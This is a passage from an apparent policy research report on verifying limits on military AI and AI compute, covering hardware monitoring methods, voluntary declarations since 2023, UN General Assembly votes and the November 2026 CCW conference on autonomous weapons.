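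*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a promising laboratory test of a power sensor clamped around the supply cable of one AI chip. The sensor recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. A program learned the patterns of permitted work, then looked for anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds.

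The program was calibrated on a recording of permitted work and depended on that recording being honest. When Kimpson slipped 90 seconds of training into a calibration recording of about 28 minutes, the program missed one disguised training run entirely and raised no extra alarms that might have warned an inspector. With an honest recording, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson also did not test an opponent who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the program.

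Sensors cannot help at a site that nobody knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can usually spot a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it needs large and unusual cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and the paper does not cover how two rivals would check each other's enforcement.

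A military model for recognising tanks could easily escape such monitoring. One H100 chip running for a month can perform roughly 10²¹ calculations, more than enough to train a typical program that recognises vehicles in video. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the lowest limit on training a new model is 10²⁴ calculations, a thousand times higher. Engineers could copy the finished model onto any number of drones, where it would run on small processors far from any data centre.

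Baker and colleagues include limits on military models among the rules that inspectors could check, but acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. Lowering the computing threshold enough to cover target recognition would mean monitoring universities, small companies and perhaps home computers, and would still not reveal whether a drone waited for approval. Monitoring data centres is more relevant to the large models that armies are starting to use for planning and intelligence, but inspecting those models in use could expose some of an army's most sensitive secrets.

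The methods for weapons and for data centres differ widely in what they would reveal to a rival and in how soon governments could use them:

| Method | What it would check | Intrusion | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Where armed drones and ships operate; large data centres | Low | Available now |
| Inspecting drones and bases | Numbers, weapons and radios | High | Available now |
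| Reading a weapon's software | How that version chooses targets | Very high | Possible, but an update can make the result useless |
| Sealed strike records | Whether an operator approved an attack | Moderate, with secrets released later | Components exist; the full system needs trials |
| Inspecting data centres | Number of chips and their declared uses | High | Available now, but labour-intensive |
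| Power sensors and network devices | Whether chips are doing hidden work | Moderate, if they protect the data | Early tests and designs |
| Security features inside chips | Amount and type of computing | Potentially low for the owner, if the chips are secure | Years away |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret programmes of any size | Moderate, with a risk of leaks | Available now; reliability unknown |

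Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least developed. Ansari cites one estimate that chips that reliably measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to enter service in sufficient numbers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because governments could make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. Relying on access is much less attractive for weapons, since a drone's owner wants above all to avoid giving inspectors extensive access to it.

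### Which rules need checking

Many laws of war have lasted without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. The last two bans are CCW protocols, so a supporter of a new protocol on autonomous weapons could reasonably ask why it would need inspectors.

One answer is that armies gave up little of value under those bans and injuries would reveal a violation, whereas an unapproved drone strike could offer a real advantage and would look like any other strike. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have more procedures, including national reports, criminal penalties and formal ways to question a suspected violator. Campaigners also publish their own investigations. These checks work partly because people can find the weapons on the ground. An army could also recover enemy drones that failed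 to explode and study their software, though encryption or self-erasing memory might prevent this.

A rule needs verification mainly when a state could gain by secretly breaking it and its rival would suffer before finding out. Most measures in the 2023 Political Declaration are not like this, because an army that skips tests or fails to train its operators mostly endangers its own troops and operations, though an accident could also harm a rival. The Declaration's lack of inspectors is therefore a smaller weakness than it would be in a ban on a useful weapon.

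Agreed signals between uncrewed ships need no inspectors either, because each navy would see whether the other used them. Limits on where and for how long a weapon may search are easier to check if they contain numbers. If governments agreed that a drone must stop searching after two hours, an opponent could sometimes show that one had attacked after five hours of searching. No outsider could show a violation of a rule that required only an "appropriate" duration.

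Investigators can often see the damage from an attack on civilians without knowing its cause. Sealed records could help them distinguish an operator's decision from a software error. The records would matter even more for a rule that a person must approve every attack, since obeying such a rule could put forces at a disadvantage in battle and violations could be easy to hide. They could also help to check a ban on autonomous attacks against people, because the victims would know that a drone had targeted them but not whether a person or software had selected them.

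A ban on possessing autonomous weapons is the limit that most needs verification and is hardest to verify. SIPRI notes that governments still disagree about which types and uses of these weapons to prohibit and which only to restrict. If they prohibit the second drone but allow the first, no available inspection could show that a rival had kept only the first. To get that assurance, they would probably have to limit both.

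## Voluntary declarations on military AI since 2023

Most measures in the 2023 Political Declaration need little verification, because an army that skips them mainly endangers itself. Rivals therefore risked little by endorsing it, or by signing the similar texts that governments drafted at three international summits. Yet China signed only one of those texts, and Russia signed none. By 2026 the United States was also refusing to sign, although most of its allies still did.

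### The American declaration

The United States issued the Declaration alone in February 2023. According to Steene and Jenks, Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed it. By 13 November, 45 states had endorsed it, and Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* put the count at 47 later that month. Growth then slowed, and the State Department listed nearly 60 states by the end of 2024.

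Some of the newcomers were not close American partners. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions Libya and the Dominican Republic alongside Britain, Japan and Australia. But neither Libya nor the Dominican Republic is a leading developer of military AI, and China, Russia and India did not join. Analysts told Wang that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options.

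The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting in Maryland in March 2024, and some governments that had not endorsed the Declaration came as observers. The endorsers divided further work among three groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight. Austria took on the oversight group.

The Declaration's status under the Trump administration is unclear. In November 2025 American diplomats told a UN committee that their country was the "gold standard" for military AI. The United States' *Explanation of vote* cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles as evidence, but did not mention the Declaration, which had asked other countries to adopt similar practices. The omission alone is weak evidence that the United States has dropped the Declaration, but a government can drop a political declaration without announcing it.

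### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023, resulted from a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament asked the government to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The summit instead produced a voluntary "call to action" on all military AI. In it, governments acknowledged risks "many of which we cannot foresee to date" (REAIM, 2023). They promised to keep humans responsible for decisions and to share good practice, but set no limit on any weapon.

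China signed the 2023 text, although Reuters reported in 2026, in a story carried by Dawn, that it stayed out of both the 2023 and 2024 texts. The list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including China and the United States, and Courthouse News also reported from The Hague that China had signed. China recommended working through the United Nations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, but evidently did not insist on it.

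The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action". It covered risk assessments, human judgment and control over the use of force, and ways to stop terrorists from using AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction. About 60 countries signed on the day, including the United States and Ukraine. About 30 others that had sent representatives, including China, did not, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

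China's embassy in Seoul did not immediately explain the refusal. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) emphasised a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. That passage was probably not the main obstacle, because two months later Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed the same principle. China may have objected to another part of the text, or to adopting rules at a summit organised by American allies.

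The organisers did not invite Russia to the summit in The Hague, as TechSpot reported, and they excluded it from the Seoul summit because of its invasion of Ukraine. Its absence from those two lists is therefore no evidence of how it would respond to an offer.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, five months later than planned. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed 20 principles on the day. Neither the United States nor China signed. The principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. The signatories also agreed to share information about their national oversight, though only "where consistent with national security".

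| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 47 in November 2023; nearly 60 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| The Hague, 2023 | 57 on the Dutch list | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
| Seoul, 2024 | 63, including later additions | Yes | No | Not invited |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 on the day; 45 on Spain's later list | No | No | No |

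The Seoul total comes from HCSS, a Dutch research institute, which counts 58 endorsers for The Hague, one more than the government's list.

### Why support fell in 2026

Some governments endorsed the A Coruña text after the summit, so comparing its initial 35 signatures with the roughly 60 from The Hague exaggerates the fall. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 signatories. Of these, 33 had also signed in The Hague and 12 had not, including Ukraine, Pakistan and Kenya. Twenty-four signatories from The Hague are not on the list.

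Eight of the 24 are NATO members: the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Most of the others, including Jordan, Qatar, Rwanda and Malaysia, are in the Middle East, Africa or Asia.

Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. A government that depends on American protection might not want to sign a text Washington had just rejected. That would fit Poland and the Baltic states, but Finland, Norway, Japan and South Korea also rely on American protection, and they all signed.

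The UN voting record also makes simple deference to Washington less likely. In December 2025 the United States opposed a General Assembly resolution on military AI. Six of the seven other missing NATO members, all except Montenegro, co-sponsored it, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. These six governments were therefore willing to disagree with the United States in public two months before the summit.

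The content of the A Coruña text may have mattered more, because its principles concerned what armed forces should do, whereas the UN resolution mainly arranged a meeting. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal obligation. After Seoul, Giacomo Persi Paoli, who worked at the same UN institute, had warned that moving "too fast, too soon" could drive countries away. Poland and the Baltic states were also leaving the landmine ban at about this time to keep more military options against Russia, and concern about Russia could have made them cautious about AI too. None of this explains why Jordan or Malaysia dropped out.

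The American refusal is harder to attribute to the text's content, because much of it resembled the Declaration that the United States had written three years earlier, including the measures on testing, training and the chain of command. The change of administration is a more likely explanation than a change in what the Pentagon could safely accept.

The result partly supports claim A, that allies agree more easily than rivals. Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members endorsed the A Coruña text, while neither China nor Russia did. But the United States, NATO's strongest member, stayed out even though the agreement demanded little, most probably because its politics had changed. Alliance membership was not enough to keep it committed to rules it had promoted.

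### Resolutions at the General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions on this subject do not bind states, but every UN member can vote on them, so the votes provide evidence about Russia's position that the first two summits could not.

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM summits, also sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. The Assembly adopted it in December 2024 with American support. The resolution asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues suggest that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. Some of those consulted also feared that initiatives outside the UN, such as REAIM and the American declaration,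 would fragment the debate. In his report of June 2025, the secretary-general recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

A second UN resolution, in December 2025, arranged three days of informal talks. It passed by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained, which fits its earlier preference for working through the UN.

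American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American forces. They described any attempt at the UN to decide the future of AI as a violation of national sovereignty. The resolution's main practical effect was only a three-day meeting, but the diplomats were worried about what might follow. They also said they would welcome talks with other countries outside the UN. Three months later, the United States declined to sign the A Coruña text, which governments had negotiated outside the UN, so it must have objected to more than the forum.

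Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the American vote to President Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance" in AI. The same explanation covers the refusal at A Coruña. In the models' terms, a government that sees itself as winning a race has less reason to accept mutual restraint, although these texts would hardly have slowed it.

Allies divided differently over a separate resolution on nuclear weapons, which asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of decisions to use them and to examine the risks of adding AI to their command systems. It passed in committee by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. Britain and France joined the United States and Russia in voting against it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Britain, France and the United States had already promised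 in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so they were probably objecting to the resolution's other content or to outside scrutiny. Having nuclear weapons predicted a country's vote on the resolution better than NATO membership did.

The informal talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". This is the most direct evidence on how Russia would respond to a treaty covering military AI in general, and it suggests that a rival outside the voluntary pledges may not accept binding law. But Russia had also voted against the resolution that only arranged the talks, so it was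 not objecting only to binding law.

### Published policies and weapons reviews

A pledge that rivals ignore can still matter if it changes what its endorsers do. The endorsers' published policies show little sign of such change, mainly because the most important endorsers wrote theirs before the Declaration. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and updated its policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023, weeks before the Declaration's launch. NATO members agreed in 2021 that military AI should be lawful, reliable and traceable, that humans should remain responsible for it, and that operators should be able to switch it off. Most of the Declaration's measures apply the same ideas.

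In November 2024, after Britain had endorsed the Declaration, its defence ministry published detailed directions for developing and using AI safely. These were meant to put into practice ethical principles that Britain had announced in June 2022, so they may not be an effect of the pledge.

Some countries that stayed out have published similar standards. India has not endorsed the Declaration or any of the three REAIM texts, but armies have their own reasons to want AI that works, and in October 2024 India's armed forces introduced a framework for judging whether their AI is reliable, safe and transparent. China told other governments in 2021, two years before it signed the text in The Hague, that humans should bear ultimate responsibility for the use of AI weapons. The statement was too general to show how Chinese officers test a system or approve an attack.

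Legal reviews of new weapons also predate the pledges. The United States has conducted them since 1974, although it has not joined the 1977 protocol that requires them. Russia and China have joined it, so they were already legally bound to conduct the reviews that the Declaration only recommends. Armed forces rarely publish their reviews, so it is impossible to compare how strictly endorsers and non-endorsers examine AI systems. A country could also conduct reviews as a formality and never reject a weapon.

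### Conduct in war

Ukraine and Russia are easier to compare than most pairs of countries because they are fighting the same war with many of the same weapons. Ukraine signed the Seoul and A Coruña texts, and Russia signed neither. Both now use drones that can lock on to a target and steer themselves through the last part of an attack if jamming cuts the operator's signal. Signing the texts did not stop Ukraine from adopting this technology, but they did not call for states to avoid it. It would be more useful to compare how carefully the two countries test their drones, but neither publishes enough information to do so.

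Israel attended the summit in The Hague but did not sign, and it is not on Spain's list either. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had approved people as targets after checking the output of a program called Lavender for as little as 20 seconds. Israel's military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database that helped analysts compare intelligence. Armies' use of software to help find targets is well documented, but how much officers relied on Lavender is disputed.

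The United States is the most important case, because it wrote the Declaration and has since used AI in a major war. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that sorts intelligence and suggests targets, during the air campaign against Iran from February to April 2026. *Newsweek* reported in November that the system had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

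One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Journalists citing American officials have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The use of Maven in the campaign is documented, but whether AI contributed to this strike has not been established.

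Even a full account might not settle whether the United States had broken its pledge. If an old map still showed the school as a military building, officers working without AI could have made the same mistake. If they approved the software's suggestions too readily, that would be "automation bias". The Declaration calls for states to train people to reduce this bias, but not to guarantee that they never show it. An investigator would need to know what training the officers had received and what the software had shown them, and outsiders have no right to see either.

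A clearer sign of American priorities came before the war, in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half. The office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The cut went against the spirit of the Declaration, which calls for rigorous testing, but it was not an obvious breach, because the Army, Navy and Air Force also test their own weapons and the Declaration lets each government decide how much testing is "appropriate".

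The Pentagon is also reorganising to use many more autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would buy drones and other robots and help the rest of the armed forces adopt them quickly. The command still needs legislation from Congress, and the target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test a system in which soldiers work directly with companies to improve equipment, and units near the front have more say over what to buy. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

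None of this violates the Declaration, which does not limit how many autonomous weapons a country may have, but it could make two of the measures harder to follow. Senior officials are supposed to oversee high-consequence systems, while Project Agincourt is meant to move decisions closer to the front. Engineers who change a drone's software every few weeks also have less time to test each version. But soldiers who work directly with engineers may find faults sooner than a distant testing office would. The effect on safety will depend on rules that the new command has yet to write.

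### Why the effect of a pledge is hard to isolate

The American case cannot show what the Declaration achieved, because the Pentagon already had the policies on which it was based. If American officers followed those policies in Iran, they might have done so without the Declaration. If they broke them, the cause could be a new administration, the pressure of a large air campaign or a weakness in the pledge.

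Comparing endorsers with other states has the same selection problem as studies of treaties, since democracies with established legal departments were more likely both to endorse and to publish policies. Countries that publish more will look more responsible, but they also give journalists more material to expose their failures. Russia says nothing about its testing, so it is impossible to say whether its practice is worse.

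The Declaration's timing also makes its effect hard to isolate. It appeared about a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while AI models were improving rapidly. Almost every large army would have revised its plans for AI in those years anyway, so a new policy in 2024 may owe more to what officers saw in Ukraine than to any pledge their government signed.

The Declaration's effect would be easiest to find in a country that had no military AI policy before endorsing it. If that country then adopted testing or oversight rules that used the Declaration's wording, and its officials named the Declaration as a source, it would deserve some of the credit. Because the Declaration sets no deadline or common format for reporting, researchers have to look for these changes one country at a time.

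## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Most rivals of the United States have not joined the voluntary texts on military AI, and it is unclear whether they would accept a treaty. The talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are the closest test of this, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the convention. In November 2026 its parties met to decide whether to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. Russia refused, the United States preferred non-binding guidelines, and the conference agreed only to write an "instrument", without deciding its legal status.

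### From informal meetings to the 2023 mandate

In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts first met in May 2014, and in 2016 the CCW's five-yearly review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which created no new obligations but affirmed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

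Many governments wanted the next review conference, in December 2021, to start treaty negotiations. Russia, India and the United States were among the opponents. The conference agreed only that the experts should keep considering proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). The parties used almost the same words in November 2022.

Two camps then put forward competing texts. In 2022 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed a list of "principles and good practices", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In 2023 fourteen delegations, mostly from Latin America, submitted a draft protocol. They included the Philippines, an American ally, and Kazakhstan, a Russian ally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group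 of Governmental Experts*.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters and opponents of a treaty could therefore work on the same text. From 2024 the group's Dutch chair drafted and revised a "rolling text". In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

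American and Russian opposition still made agreement doubtful on 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's work (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group adopted a text that day, but most of it restated existing law. The review conference in November then had to decide whether to turn the text into a treaty.

### Votes at the General Assembly

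No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes show how governments act when they cannot block a decision. Since 2023 Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons each year. It goes first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, and then to the full Assembly (the plenary). The table gives totals as votes for, against and abstaining, and shows how individual countries voted in the plenary.

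| Year | First Committee | Plenary | United States | Russia | China | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes | No | Abstained | No | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes | No | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No | No | Abstained | Yes or absent | No |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The plenary votes for 2023 and 2024 come from two UN voting records, both called *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2023; UN General Assembly, 2024). The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that opposed the 2025 text or abstained, and India is not among them. The UN library's entry for the 2025 resolution lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, which is almost certainly a clerical error, since China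 abstained and Russia voted against it. The October 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These majorities overstate support for a treaty, because the resolutions from 2023 to 2025 did not start negotiations on one. In 2023 the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A year later it arranged informal talks in New York (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, 2024). In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the 2025 resolution did not reflect most countries' wish to start negotiating. Governments that oppose a binding treaty could vote for all three resolutions, and Britain, Japan and South Korea are not listed as opposing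 or abstaining in any year.

The United States changed its vote from yes to no between 2024 and 2025. The new administration in Washington is a more likely cause than the wording, since the 2025 text was less demanding in one respect. It only encouraged further exchanges, while the 2024 text had arranged a meeting. Israel also went from abstaining to voting no.

Russia's position has not changed. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, its delegate told the committee in 2023 that Russia opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium on developing or using these weapons, arguing that they can be more effective than a human operator and make fewer mistakes. Russia could not block the resolution and had no procedural reason to oppose a treaty as such, so its statement is good evidence that it objects to binding rules themselves.

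India has softened its votes, but its policy may not have changed. In 2023 it was the only state to vote against a paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons. It may have objected because the paragraph mentioned human rights law as well as humanitarian law. At the end of 2024, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) still listed India with Israel, Russia and the United States as countries that had used the CCW's consensus rule to prevent progress.

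The 2024 vote also divided Europe. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine had voted yes in 2023 but abstained on the 2024 resolution, which arranged talks in New York. In 2025, when the text arranged no such talks, only Poland of the six abstained again. These governments may have abstained in 2024 because they did not want a process to develop outside the CCW, where the result might not bind Russia. If so, their votes matter for any plan to write a treaty elsewhere.

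### The conference of November 2026

The trouble began the week before the conference, when Russia refused to approve the agendas of two routine CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, unless the parties restricted when observers could speak. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia's real target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and often uses its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia wanted to make observers wait until the end of the day to speak and to let any party stop them if they became "politicised". Ireland called this "a prospective veto". The United States and Britain also objected, and both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

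Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia also blocked the agenda of the review conference on Monday 16 November. The delegates got around this by holding private, informal talks without the observers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already asked them in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

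Most delegations supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen wanted to finish within one year, including the seven that led the campaign (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed the American timetable and said that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

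From Thursday the proposal for a protocol by 2028 grew weaker with each draft. The fullest account is by Løvold, who favours binding rules:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
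| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would probably be a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. The 2:00 draft had dropped any promise of a binding result, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection was odd, because the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions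 to accept negotiations of any kind. That could have been true or a bargaining tactic.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a *Guardian* report in which diplomats accused Russia of deliberately wasting time but said American delegates were looking for a compromise. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text. Both accounts could be accurate if the United States helped to remove the commitment to a protocol early on and then accepted negotiations whose outcome it could veto, while Russia rejected even those.

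The conference announced on 21 November that the Group of Governmental Experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under humanitarian law. In 2028 the group will report back and recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Any party will be able to block the instrument and any decision to make it binding.

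The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots criticised it as a diluted mandate. There is some support for Thöni's view in the earlier mandates, in which the parties asked the experts for "possible measures" in 2021 and "elements of an instrument" in 2023. Now the experts have to write the instrument itself. But the new mandate uses the same verb, "elaborate", as the 2021 mandate, which led to two years of talks and no treaty, and the parties are no closer to agreeing on whether the result should be law.

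### National positions

The sources differ on some countries' positions, partly because a government that leaves the legal form open can be classed as either a moderate or an opponent. According to Stanciuc, France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument". The *Guardian* counted both among the countries that resisted a new law. The table gives each country's most recent known position.

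| Country | Position on a treaty | Relations with the major powers |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Rejects binding rules and refused to "negotiate" | – |
| United States | Wants voluntary guidelines | – |
| Israel | Resisted binding rules | Close American partner |
| India | Opposed the 2023 resolution, then abstained in 2024 | Partner of both the United States and Russia |
| China | Supports a ban on using a narrow class of weapons | Rival of the United States |
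| Britain, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye | Resisted binding rules | American allies |
| France, Germany | Would accept an instrument that is not wholly binding | American allies |
| Belgium | Wanted a binding protocol within a year | American ally |
| Austria, Ireland | Wanted a binding protocol within a year | Neutral |
| Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Wanted a binding protocol within a year | American partners, to varying degrees |
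| Ukraine | Supports or would accept a protocol | Depends on Western arms |
| Pakistan | Proposed elements of a legal instrument in 2024 | Close partner of China |
| Kazakhstan | Helped to write a draft protocol in 2023 | Russian ally |

NATO's members included a leader of the campaign for a treaty, several countries that resisted one, and the United States, which wanted to spend five years on guidelines. Russia's partners are also divided. Armenia, Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela co-sponsored the 2025 General Assembly resolution that Russia opposed, while Belarus and North Korea voted with Russia. Allies may agree easily on principles for testing and training, but a government's alliances do not reliably predict its position on binding limits on weapons.

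Military industry explains more of the disagreement, but not all of it. Russia, the United States, Israel, Türkiye, South Korea and Britain all have large arms industries that are working on autonomous systems, and most of the treaty's leading supporters do not. Ukraine is an exception because it relies on drones more than almost any other country but is open to a protocol, perhaps because one that Russia joined would protect Ukrainians too.

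China is the hardest case. The *Guardian* reported that China expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. China has taken similar positions before, in its own words. In a 2016 position paper it supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons, similar to the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. In 2018 its delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. It described an unacceptable weapon as one that:

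- carries enough explosive or other means to kill;
- has no human control during its entire mission;
- cannot be stopped once it has started;
- kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China appears to mean that a weapon must have all five features to be banned. A drone that chose its own targets but had a working off switch would still be allowed. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that killed anyone in its path, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore accept such a treaty without giving up much, and it would still be free to develop even the forbidden weapons.

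China's position suggests that a state outside the voluntary pledges might still accept a treaty. China declined to sign the summit texts in Seoul and A Coruña, but it has supported a binding protocol of some kind for a decade. Nobody has tested how far that support goes, because Russia's objections meant that China did not have to say which weapons it would give up.

### The consensus rule and the major powers

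Advocates of a treaty often blame the CCW's consensus rule for the result, and they are partly right. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. The convention has 128 parties, so a majority vote would very probably have started negotiations on a protocol.

The consensus rule also affected how the majority behaved. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told *Politico*, which Stanciuc cites. The rule also let Russia use an unrelated quarrel over the EU's criticism of the war in Ukraine to disrupt the talks, which would have been harder if the parties could have voted on procedure. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the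 CCW used to be an aspiration but has become a requirement, so any state can gain influence by withholding its agreement.

But the rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the CCW has produced binding law under it. The parties agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, tightened the rules on landmines in 1996 and adopted the protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The major military powers accepted all three because none took away a weapon they considered essential, but they value autonomous weapons more highly.

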